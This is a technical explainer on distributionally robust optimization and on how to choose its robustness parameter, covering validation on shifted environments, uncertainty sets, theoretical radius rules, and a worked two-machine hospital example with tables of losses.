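# Choosing a robustness parameter by validating on shifted environments: practice and the risk of overfitting to one shift

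## What a robustness parameter is and how validation environments are used to set it

A robustness parameter is a number that sets how much protection a trained model gets against data that differ from its training data. At one end of its range, training aims for good average performance on data like those already collected. Further along, training gives up some of that average performance for smaller losses if conditions change. Practitioners usually have to choose the number without knowing how conditions will change. A common approach is to train a model at each of several values, test the models on data from a place, period or population that the training data left out, and keep the value whose model performs best.

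### Environments and shifts

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is anything that produces data with its own distribution, such as a single hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose environments include 5 hospitals, 323 wildlife cameras and 2,586 writers of product reviews. The source is the distribution the training data come from, such as the patients of a few hospitals that shared their scans. The target is the distribution the model will meet in use, such as the patients of another hospital that later buys the software. Any difference between source and target is a distribution shift.

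There are two basic kinds of shift. In an X-shift, also called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, the new hospital may treat older patients, but a patient of a given age with a given scan is as likely to have a tumor as before. In a Y|X-shift, the relation itself changes. For example, people with the same job and schooling may earn more in one state than in another, so a model trained in one state to predict income from job and schooling goes wrong in the other even if the mix of people is identical.

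Real cases often contain both kinds of shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would stop buying within a year. The retailer trained its model on people who first bought something between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, after never offering more than 20% off. A year later it applied the model to newly arrived customers. These customers looked different from the old ones, which is an X-shift. Large discounts sent by email had also been associated with a higher risk of leaving and were now associated with a lower one, which is a Y|X-shift. The neural network's AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer) fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and a tree-based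 model did about as badly.

The most common kind of shift depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that image problems mostly involve X-shifts, because people label a photograph much the same way wherever it was taken. Tables of records tend to lack columns that affect the outcome. When the missing factor differs between two places, the relation between the recorded columns and the outcome differs too, which is a Y|X-shift.

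### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given *n* training examples and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on one example, ERM solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with the largest expected loss over a whole set of distributions, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

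$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

(Strictly, the inner maximum is a supremum, since there may be no distribution that attains it.) The formula can be read as a game in which the modeler picks θ and an adversary then picks the worst distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ for that θ. The adversary is only a device for describing the formula, but it makes clear that the modeler has to specify what the adversary may do and how much of it.

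Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Sets defined by moments include every distribution with those moments, including some very implausible ones. Researchers later turned to sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution, usually the training sample. That distance is the radius. At radius zero, the set contains only the training sample, and DRO becomes ERM.

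### Common uncertainty sets and their parameters

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives divergence balls and Wasserstein balls as the standard examples of sets defined by a distance. The two types of ball correspond to quite different adversaries.

In a divergence ball, the adversary reweights the training examples, and the radius limits how uneven the weights can get. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences are two common measures of this unevenness. With either, the adversary cannot give weight to an example outside the training sample, so a ball around that sample contains no new inputs, whatever its radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the approximation that, for small radii, the worst-case loss is about the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation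 of the losses. For the chi-squared ball, that multiple is the square root of the radius, so a radius of 0.04 adds about a fifth of a standard deviation.

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves the data. The usual picture is a pile of sand that someone must carry to a new shape, paying for each grain by the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the cheapest total cost, and the radius is the adversary's budget. A common variant makes it infinitely expensive to alter a label, so only the inputs move. For logistic regression and several other linear models, Blanchet and colleagues note, this variant is exactly equivalent to minimizing

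$$\text{average training loss} + r\,\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

where *r* is the radius and the norm depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Anyone who has tuned the weight of such a penalty has tuned a Wasserstein radius, whether or not they thought of it that way.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the loss over the worst fraction α of cases, and this tail level α is the robustness parameter. At α = 1 CVaR is the plain average, and at α = 0.1 only the worst tenth of cases counts, so a smaller α gives more robustness. CVaR is also a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every reweighting that gives no example more than 1/α times its usual weight, or ten times at α = 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues describe the more general result that a large family of risk measures can be written as worst-case expectations over particular sets.

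Sometimes the modeler can name the groups whose shares might change. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined their uncertainty set as all mixtures of known groups. One of their datasets shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Since the expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training reduces to minimizing the highest group loss.

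This set has no radius, but the modeler still has to choose a number, which can be an ordinary training setting such as the penalty on large weights. Large neural networks can fit every training example, which brings the worst group's training loss near zero and leaves the robust objective little to improve. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared size of the network's weights from the default 0.0001 to 0.1. Accuracy on the worst group in the test data rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5%.

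A penalty weight can also replace the radius. Instead of limiting how far the adversary can move the data from the source, the method applies a penalty for each unit of departure. Duan and colleagues use two penalty weights, one for X-shift and one for Y|X-shift. A larger weight makes the effective uncertainty set smaller, whereas a larger radius makes it bigger. Robust satisficing, a relative of DRO, uses a different parameter. The user sets an acceptable loss τ, and the method then looks for the model whose loss grows most slowly as the data move away from the source.

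Every form of the parameter involves the same tradeoff. As Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, a small radius may leave the target outside the set, while a large one reduces ordinary performance to protect against shifts that never come. Duan and colleagues compare that loss to an insurance premium.

### How the parameter decides which model to deploy

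Suppose a shop's source data is 80% city customers and 20% rural customers. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on city customers and 0.5 on rural ones. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. On the source data, model A's loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 and model B's is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22, so ERM picks A.

Now let an adversary move a share ρ of the population from city to rural. Every unit moved costs model A 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and model B only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Both models do worse on rural customers, so the adversary uses the whole allowance, and the worst-case losses are

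- model A: 0.18 + 0.4ρ
- model B: 0.22 + 0.1ρ

The two lines cross where 0.3ρ = 0.04, that is at ρ ≈ 0.133.

| Share ρ the adversary may move | Worst-case loss, model A | Worst-case loss, model B | DRO picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.220 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.225 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.230 | A |
| 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.233 | tie |
| 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.240 | B |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.300 | B |

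Nothing about the models or the training data changes from row to row. The parameter alone decides which model the shop deploys. (Here ρ is in fact a radius: it is the total variation distance between the old and new customer shares, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event.)

Suppose next that the shop has data from a second town, where the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and each model's loss within each group is unchanged. Model A's loss there is 0.26 and model B's is 0.24, so validation on that town favors any ρ above 0.133. Both ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.7 lead to model B, so this validation can't be used to choose between them. The result also depends on which town the data come from. In a third town with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, model A's loss would be 0.200 and model B's 0.225, so validation would favor a ρ below 0.133.

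### Validation protocols and what each one assumes

Theory gives rates at which the radius should shrink as the sample grows, but most of them concern sampling error rather than a lasting shift. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. Every way of choosing the parameter therefore depends on some assumption about how the target relates to the available data.

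*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for methods that must work in unseen environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many papers did not explain how hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, were chosen. They argued that choosing them is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a procedure for doing so is incomplete.

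#### Training-environment validation

The modeler splits each training environment into a larger part for fitting and a smaller part for scoring (80% and 20% in DomainBed), pools the smaller parts, and keeps the candidate that scores best on the pool. This makes sense if the target resembles the mixture of training environments.

The protocol is poorly suited to choosing a robustness parameter, since validation data without a shift can show little of the benefit of robustness. In the shop example, held-out customers from the source have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so model A always has the lower average loss. But model B always has the lower worst-group loss, at 0.3 compared with 0.5 for model A. The modeler therefore decides how much robustness to seek by choosing the score. Worst-group scoring is still used. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for shifts in which the link between a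 record's origin and its label changes, combines it with a random search over hyperparameters.

#### Leave-one-environment-out validation

Here the modeler holds out one training environment, trains each candidate on the others, and scores it on the one held out. After repeating this for every training environment, the modeler picks the candidate with the best average score and retrains it on all the training environments. Duan and colleagues set their two penalty weights this way.

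Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the assumption as a "meta-distribution" over environments, from which both the training environments and the target are drawn. For hospitals, this means a new hospital should differ from the known ones in roughly the way they differ from one another. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, cautions that the shifts among observed environments may not represent the shift to a new one, and found no reliable gain from using them over training-environment validation. The protocol also requires more computation, because with three training environments each candidate needs three fits for scoring instead of one.

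Besides averaging the scores, Zaveri tried a blend of the mean and the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation across environments. These rules can select different candidates. For example, if one candidate gets accuracies of 90, 90 and 60 on three held-out environments and another gets 78, 79 and 77, the first has the higher mean, 80 to 78. Subtracting the standard deviation gives the first about 66 and the second about 77, so that rule selects the second.

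#### A separate shifted validation environment

The modeler can also reserve an environment for validation, separate from the training and test environments. With five hospitals, one might train on three, choose parameters on the fourth and test on the fifth. Koh and colleagues provide shifted validation sets for this purpose in WILDS. Choosing parameters this way assumes that the shift from training to validation resembles the shift from training to target in kind and size.

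When the environments are periods of time, the validation environment is usually the period just after the training data. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to automated trading. For Apple and Tesla shares in 2019, trade counts and bid–ask spreads differed visibly between the validation and test windows, yet the validation ranking of robustness parameters remained informative. For MKC, a quieter and less liquid stock, the distributions shifted more in 2020, and market conditions left little room for the robust settings to differ from one another in the test window. These results fit the assumption reasonably well, but moving between windows of the same stock is a fairly mild shift.

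A looser variant takes the parameter from a different dataset. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) sets the parameter that controls the size of a Wasserstein neighborhood to 0.2, based on worst-group validation accuracy on one census dataset, and keeps that value for all the other datasets. Accuracy on the census data barely varied across the values tried, so the choice is harmless there, but such flat results are little evidence of whether 0.2 suits the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz discuss a similar proposal and observe that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related.

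#### Oracle validation

Oracle validation chooses the parameter using data from the target. It requires labeled target data and a target that doesn't change afterwards, but no assumption about how source and target relate. In many applications, the modeler lacks labeled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reject oracle validation as a benchmarking method and include it only for reference, with a limit of 20 evaluations on the target per algorithm. They warn that the results can still overstate a method's performance, because the choice uses target data, or understate it, because the limit rules out some candidates.

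Oracle validation is practical when a little target data is available. Zeng and colleagues studied 7,650 pairings of a source US state with a different target state, and selected hyperparameters on 32 labeled examples from the target state. Their results for models "without adaptation" therefore still depend on target labels. Thirty-two examples is also a small sample for choosing between close candidates. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score from 32 independent examples is about seven percentage points.

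### The basic recipe

The protocols differ in where the validation data come from. The rest of the procedure is much the same:

1. Set aside a test environment before fitting anything.
2. Pick the validation environment, or the rotation of environments, and decide on the score.
3. Write down a grid of candidate values for the robustness parameter. Include the value that gives plain ERM, so that "no extra robustness" is one of the possible answers.
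4. Train a model for each candidate on the training environments.
5. Score each model on the validation environment.
6. Choose the candidate with the best score. If the protocol calls for it, retrain with that value on all the source data.
7. Evaluate the chosen model on the test environment, and do not go back to step 3 because of what comes out.

Researchers rarely tune the robustness parameter alone, since learning rate, model size and length of training all interact with it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that model class and hyperparameter selection mattered more for performance than the uncertainty set or its radius. Searching a full grid of these settings takes a lot of compute, so researchers often sample combinations instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 per algorithm and test environment, and Zaveri's later experiments used a pool of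 64. Because one method may beat another only because its random search happened to draw better settings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with fresh hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits.

The untouched test environment in step 1 matters because the best validation score is a biased estimate of future performance. A candidate can score best partly by chance, and a rule that maximizes some measure of robustness will always select a candidate that looks robust on that measure. Zaveri applies the same caution to choosing the rule. If a researcher tries several rules and keeps the one with the best target results, those targets can no longer serve as evidence that the rule works. Zaveri developed a rule on two image benchmarks while looking at all the target results, froze it, and only then tested it on two others.

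## What theory says about the size of the uncertainty set

In step 3 of the recipe, the modeler picks a grid of candidate values and trains a model for each one. A formula that gave the right value directly would save most of that work. Statisticians have derived several formulas for the radius, but nearly all of them protect against having too few examples from the source, while the modeler is worried about a target that differs from the source.

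### Covering the source distribution

A training sample is a rough picture of the source, and the rougher it is, the further it lies from the source in Wasserstein distance. Nobody can measure that distance without knowing the source, but statisticians can bound how large it is likely to be for a sample of a given size. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used such a bound to set the radius. The modeler picks a tolerable probability of failure β, say 5%, and sets

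$$r_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,\,d)},$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of dimensions in each. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on *d* and on how quickly the tails of the source fall off, and the formula applies once *n* is large enough. The ball around the sample then contains the source with probability at least 1 − β.

If the ball contains the source distribution, the worst expected loss over the ball is at least as high as the expected loss on the source. So with probability at least 1 − β, the worst-case loss from training is an upper bound on the model's average loss on new source data.

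The problem is that the exponent gets closer to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Leaving the constants aside, 10,000 examples give a radius of 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.01 in 2 dimensions, but 10,000^(−1/20), or about 0.63, in 20. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in 2 dimensions and about a million times as much in 20. A radius of 0.01 in 20 dimensions would take 10^40 examples, and 20 columns is not many for a table. (In exactly 2 dimensions the underlying inequality is slightly more complicated.) In the sand-pile picture, turning the sample into the source means carrying nearly all the sand a long way, because in many dimensions a typical new point lies far from even its nearest training example.

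Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using this radius in practice. The constants from the proof are too conservative, so the ball is larger than it needs to be. The upper limit on the loss can also hold when the source is outside the ball, and the formula ignores everything about the sample except its size. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) adds that the covering criterion ignores the loss function, so the radius is the same whether the modeler wants a full predictive model or a simple average.

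Some divergence balls cannot contain the source distribution at any radius. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample contains only distributions over the observed data points, so it never contains a continuous source.

### Covering only the best parameters

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best model parameters as the source, not necessarily the source itself. Many distributions meet that condition, and the nearest of them is usually much closer to the sample than the source is.

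When estimating an average under squared loss, the best single guess for any distribution is its mean. The ball therefore only has to reach a distribution with the correct mean, which can be closer to the sample than the true distribution is. The nearest such distribution is the sample itself, shifted without changing its shape until its mean is correct. Its distance from the original sample is exactly the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. With 10,000 examples, each containing 20 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is typically about √(20/10,000), or 0.045.

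The same reasoning works for regression. The best parameters θ of a linear model satisfy the equations

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\theta^{\top}x)\,x\right]=0,$$

one for each input. In a sample of size *n*, the averages miss zero by an amount of order n^(−1/2), so moving the data by a similar amount is enough to fix them. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy take the smallest radius for which the ball contains a suitable distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a fixed number of dimensions the required movement is of order n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/d) for covering in more than 2 dimensions.

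For one popular method this leads to an explicit recipe. The square-root LASSO is linear regression with a penalty λ on the sum of the absolute coefficients. It is equivalent to DRO with a transport cost based on squared distance, and λ is the square root of the radius. Under regularity conditions, the rule gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2d}\right)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

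where 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. At 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, λ is about 0.062 for 2 inputs and 0.083 for 20. So ten times as many inputs raise the penalty by about a third. In tests on simulated and real data, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy found that the formula performed about as well as cross-validation, which has to refit the model for every candidate value.

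Even with a radius this small, Blanchet and colleagues explain in their review of DRO, the estimated parameters have a bias of order n^(−1/2) in large samples, while varying as much from sample to sample as ERM's do. This makes the robust estimate hard to justify by squared error in the parameters alone. Blanchet and colleagues call this a valid criticism, but reply that squared error is not the only criterion of interest.

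### Calibrating on unshifted data

One such criterion is how much a decision's results vary. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied DRO with a divergence penalty whose strength depends on a parameter δ. At δ = 0 the method is ordinary optimization on the sample, and larger values give more robustness. They found that when δ is small, the variance of the reward on new data from the same source falls roughly in proportion to δ, while the average reward changes by only about δ² plus a term proportional to δ/n, where n is the sample size.

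This happens because ordinary optimization puts the decision near the peak of expected reward, where the curve is flat, so a small step away barely lowers the expected reward. The variance usually has no peak or trough there, so the same step changes it noticeably. For example, suppose that moving a decision by *x* makes expected profit 100 − x² and the variance of profit 50 − 10x. Moving by 0.1 then lowers expected profit by 0.01 and the variance by 1.

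Gotoh, Kim and Lim also prove that, up to a constant, the variance measures how fast the expected reward drops as the adversary starts to reweight the data. Reducing the variance therefore protects against small reweightings, even though the calculation never uses data from a different distribution.

Gotoh and colleagues criticize two common ways of choosing δ. The first, fixing a conventional confidence level of 90% or 95%, ignores the data and the objective and tends to give decisions that are far too cautious. The second is to choose the δ with the best estimated average reward. Because a small δ barely changes the average, this method bases the choice on a side effect of robustness, and it sometimes selects zero. Gotoh and colleagues instead use the bootstrap (drawing many new samples from the existing one, with replacement) to estimate both the mean and the variance of the reward for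 a range of δ values, and choose from the resulting curve. Their values are typically much smaller than those implied by the usual confidence levels, and larger than those that maximize the average.

Ordinary cross-validation is simpler, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend it alongside the bootstrap. They tested it on a simulated market of ten assets, with 28 candidate radii from 0 to 0.9. Performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. At very large radii, the portfolio approached equal shares in all ten assets regardless of the data. To choose a radius, they trained on 80% of the sample and scored on the other 20%. They also repeated this five times with different held-out fifths, averaged the five chosen radii and solved the problem again with all the data. The repeated version took five times as much computation, but it gave slightly better portfolios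 and made the worst-case loss a much more reliable upper limit on the true loss. They note, however, that tuning for better average performance can make this limit less reliable.

### Why these radii shrink to zero

All of these methods address the gap between the sample and the source. That gap shrinks as data accumulate, so the radius should shrink too. The gap between the source and the target does not depend on the sample size. The table below compares the rates with a source-to-target distance of 0.3.

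| Training examples | Covering radius, 2 dimensions | Covering radius, 20 dimensions | Radius for the mean only, 20 dimensions | Distance from source to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.794 | 0.447 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.631 | 0.045 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.004 | 0.3 |

The covering columns leave out the constants. If a hospital follows the rule for the mean and collects a hundred times as much data, its radius shrinks to a tenth, which leaves it less protected against differences in the next hospital's patients. The covering radius in 20 dimensions stays above 0.3 throughout, but only because the sample still represents the source poorly.

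Cross-validation on source data has the same limitation, since with unlimited data no positive radius can beat ERM on held-out source examples. The mean–variance curve is a partial exception, because a modeler who dislikes variance may want a positive δ however large the sample is. But that δ depends on how much the modeler dislikes variance on source data, not on how far the target is from the source.

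A modeler can keep the radius fixed at, say, 0.3. Blanchet and colleagues review results showing that the trained model then approaches the one that would be optimal for a ball of radius 0.3 around the true source. Statistical theory can therefore be used to assess how accurately the data solve the problem for a given radius, but not whether that radius was the right choice. Blanchet and colleagues say that the choice depends partly on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and describe choosing both the set and its size as "not purely a statistical problem".

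### A bound that includes the shift

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on the target, which is the trained model's expected loss there minus the lowest expected loss that any available model could achieve there. They note that some earlier work did allow a fixed radius, but measured success by the worst loss over the uncertainty set. Bounds of that kind only get worse as the radius grows, so they can't show the benefit of a larger radius.

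Let *D* be the Wasserstein distance from source to target, and let *L* be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For DRO with radius *r*, the bound comes to

$$\underbrace{L\cdot\max(D-r,\,0)}_{\text{sensitivity to shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Lambda_r}_{\text{regularization penalty}}\;+\;\underbrace{(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The sensitivity term is *L* times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. At *r* = 0 that distance is *D*, and the term is the same as ERM's. The term shrinks as *r* grows and is zero once *r* is at least *D*.

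The regularization penalty Λ_r measures the downside of caution. It is the largest possible increase in expected loss, for the model that is best on the source, when the distribution shifts by at most *r* from the source. The penalty is zero at *r* = 0 and never decreases as *r* grows.

The remainder doesn't depend on the radius. Part of it is the difference between the lowest achievable losses on the source, $J_S$, and on the target, $J_T$. The rest is sampling error, which falls at the rate n^(−1/2) even in many dimensions. Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate of the covering rule because they track errors in the expected loss and don't need the whole sample to be close to the whole source. But their proof assumes that the data and the loss are bounded.

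Only two terms in the bound depend on *r*. As *r* rises toward *D*, the sensitivity term falls by *L* per unit of radius, while the penalty rises by at most *L*, because the loss can't change by more than *L* per unit of movement. Beyond *D*, the sensitivity term is zero and the penalty can still grow. No radius therefore gives a smaller bound than *r* = *D*. For example, if *L* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of radius, the two terms add up to 0.5 at *r* = 0, 0.35 at *r* = 0.25, 0.2 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.4 at *r* = 1.

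So the best radius under this bound is the size of the shift, which the modeler doesn't know.

It is also only an upper bound, and a better bound doesn't always mean a better model. In an example from Li and colleagues, every source observation is *z* = 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and the modeler chooses θ between 0 and 1. ERM picks θ = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1, which means DRO adds no protection here. The bound reflects this, since the penalty grows exactly as fast as the sensitivity falls. Similarly, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that in the classic problem of how much stock to order, a Wasserstein ball of any radius leads to the same order as ERM if the adversary may move demand anywhere. In such problems, tuning the radius doesn't help unless the modeler also changes the shape of the set.

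### When the size of the shift is known

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius and selects the model with the smallest number *k* such that, under every distribution, the expected loss exceeds τ by at most *k* times that distribution's distance from the training sample.

The bound for robust satisficing has the same structure as the one for DRO. Its sensitivity term is *kD*, where *k* is at most *L*, and its penalty is ε, the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO reduces the distance that counts in the bound, while robust satisficing reduces the loss per unit of distance. In the example with |1 − θz|, a tolerance of ε = 0.6 gives θ = 0.4. If the target is *z* = 2, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for ERM and DRO. If there is no shift, its loss is 0.6 and theirs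 is zero.

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same partial information about the shift. Suppose first that the modeler knows the distance *D* but not the direction. DRO can use *D* as its radius, which makes its sensitivity term zero. Robust satisficing needs an acceptable loss τ, which Li and colleagues set to the worst loss that the ERM model could suffer within distance *D*. The two penalties are then equal up to sampling error, but robust satisficing still has its sensitivity term *kD*, so DRO has the smaller bound. This result depends on how τ is set, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration rules may not be the best in practice.

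They tested the result on a simulated seller of two products who has to order stock before knowing demand. A missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and a leftover unit of either costs 1. Average demand for both products is 50 on the source, and on the target it has moved by a known distance in one of 500 random directions. Since an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have no effect here, the adversary may only move the average demand, and the shape of the distribution stays fixed. (This restriction is itself a fairly strong piece of information about the shift.)

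DRO had lower overall losses than robust satisficing at every reported shift size, and robust satisficing did worse than ERM. But knowing the size of the shift did not make DRO better than ERM for every direction of shift. DRO ordered more of product 2 because shortages of it cost more. This saved a lot when demand for product 2 rose and lost a smaller amount when the shift mainly raised demand for product 1.

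### When the direction of the shift is known

In the opposite case, the modeler knows which way the data will move but has to guess how far. For instance, a retailer may be sure that demand will rise, but not by how much. The guess defines one hypothetical target. DRO uses the distance to this target as its radius, and robust satisficing uses the ERM model's loss on it as τ.

Robust satisficing now has the lower penalty, up to sampling error. Its penalty depends on the one distribution the modeler named, while DRO's depends on the worst distribution at that distance in any direction. Robust satisficing also has the lower sensitivity term if the guessed distance is at most 1 − *k*/*L* times the true distance. For example, if *k* is 60% of *L*, the guess has to be at most 40% of the true distance.

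If the guess is right or too large, the ball reaches the target and DRO's sensitivity term is zero. Robust satisficing still has the lower penalty, so the bounds don't determine which method is better. However, if the shift is in the direction that hurts the source-trained model most, robust satisficing loses this advantage because the named distribution is also the worst one. DRO then has the lower bound unless the guess is much too small.

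The simulations fit this pattern reasonably well. For the two-product seller, Li and colleagues set the true shift at 16 and tried guesses from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for product 2, robust satisficing could beat DRO at low guesses, and DRO did better once the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for product 1, both methods protected the wrong product, and large guesses made the results worse. The next section discusses this problem of direction.

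In a larger simulation, ten stores order stock in advance and can later ship goods to one another or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Robust satisficing again had lower total costs than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO overstocked the stores and cost substantially more than both ERM and robust satisficing. At 20 per unit, it ordered less and could cost less than robust satisficing. The harm from a bad guess therefore depends on the costs in the application, not only on whether the guess is too high or too low.

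### What a validation environment adds

Both results rely on a fact about the target that can't be learned from source data. The shop example from the previous section shows why every formula needs such a fact. Model A is better in a town with 75% city customers, and model B is better in one with 60%, but the shop's records from its first town are the same in either case. Any rule that uses only those records gives the same ρ for both towns and so picks the wrong model in one of them. More data from the first town would not help. A very large ρ would not help either, because it would select model B everywhere.

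The missing information can come from many places. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio problem in which researchers used stock option prices, which reflect how much traders expect each stock to move, to set the adversary's penalty for altering returns. The penalty was lower for stocks that traders expected to move a lot and higher for the others, which changes the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size.

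A validation environment is one real example of a shift, with a size and a direction. One could measure its distance from the training data and use that as the radius, and some published methods do something similar by choosing a radius that covers most of a collection of shifted batches. In high dimensions, this has the same problem as the covering rule. Even two samples of patients from the same hospital can be far apart in Wasserstein distance, so the measured distance includes both shift and sampling error.

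Scoring the candidates on the validation environment avoids measuring distances. It requires only an average loss for each candidate, and the error in an average falls at the rate n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. The score also reflects the direction of the shift, because it measures each model's loss on the shift that occurred rather than on the worst shift of the same size.

How well the choice carries over to the target depends on the distance *V* between the validation environment and the target. Each candidate's expected loss differs between the two environments by at most *LV*. In the worst case, the chosen candidate's loss is *LV* higher on the target than in validation and the best candidate's is *LV* lower, so the chosen candidate's loss on the target is at most 2*LV* above that of the best candidate on the grid, plus sampling error. With *L* = 1 and *V* = 0.05, this gap is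 at most 0.1 before sampling error. With *V* = 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing if the loss runs from 0 to 1. The limit doesn't depend on the distance between the validation environment and the training data, so a validation environment that differs sharply from the training data is not necessarily a good one.

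## Why a parameter tuned on one shift can fail on another

The limit of 2*LV* from the previous section bounds how badly a choice can transfer. The example below shows what a bad transfer looks like, with losses that can be checked by hand. The example is invented and doesn't describe a real hospital.

### An example with two inputs

A hospital wants to estimate the severity, *S*, of a patient's disease. *S* has mean 0 and variance 1. Two machines each report *S* plus independent noise of variance 1, and the model's estimate is $w_1$ times the first reading plus $w_2$ times the second. The loss is the average squared error.

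Another hospital has similar patients but calibrates its machines differently. This adds a constant *a* to every reading from its first machine and a constant *b* to every reading from its second. The model's expected loss there is

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2+(w_1a+w_2b)^2.$$

The first term is large when the weights add up to much less than 1, because the model then underestimates severe cases. The next two terms come from the noise in the machines. Only the last term depends on the shift.

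This is both an X-shift and a Y|X-shift. A patient with a reading of 1 on both machines has an expected severity of 2/3 at the original hospital, but 0 at a hospital with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.

With unlimited data from the original hospital, ERM gives each reading a weight of 1/3. Its loss is 0.333 without a shift and 0.778 if one machine is off by 2. A model that always answers 0 has a loss of 1 everywhere.

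### Protecting one input

Suppose the modeler distrusts the first machine and defines an uncertainty set in which *a* can be anything from −*r* to *r* while *b* stays at 0. The worst case is an offset of *r* in either direction, and the weights that minimize the loss there are

$$w_1=\frac{1}{3+2r^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{1+r^2}{3+2r^2}.$$

A larger radius moves weight from the first reading to the second. The modeler chooses the radius by trying four values and validating each on a hospital where *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.

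| Radius | Weights | Loss, no shift | Loss, *a* = 2 (validation) | Loss, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 1/5, 2/5 | 0.360 | 0.520 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1/11, 5/11 | 0.421 | 0.455 | 1.248 |
| 4 | 1/35, 17/35 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 1.416 |

Validation selects a radius of 2, which lowers the loss at the validation hospital from 0.778 to 0.455. As this kind of shift grows from *a* = 0 to *a* = 3, the model's loss stays between 0.42 and 0.50, while ERM's rises from 0.33 to 1.33.

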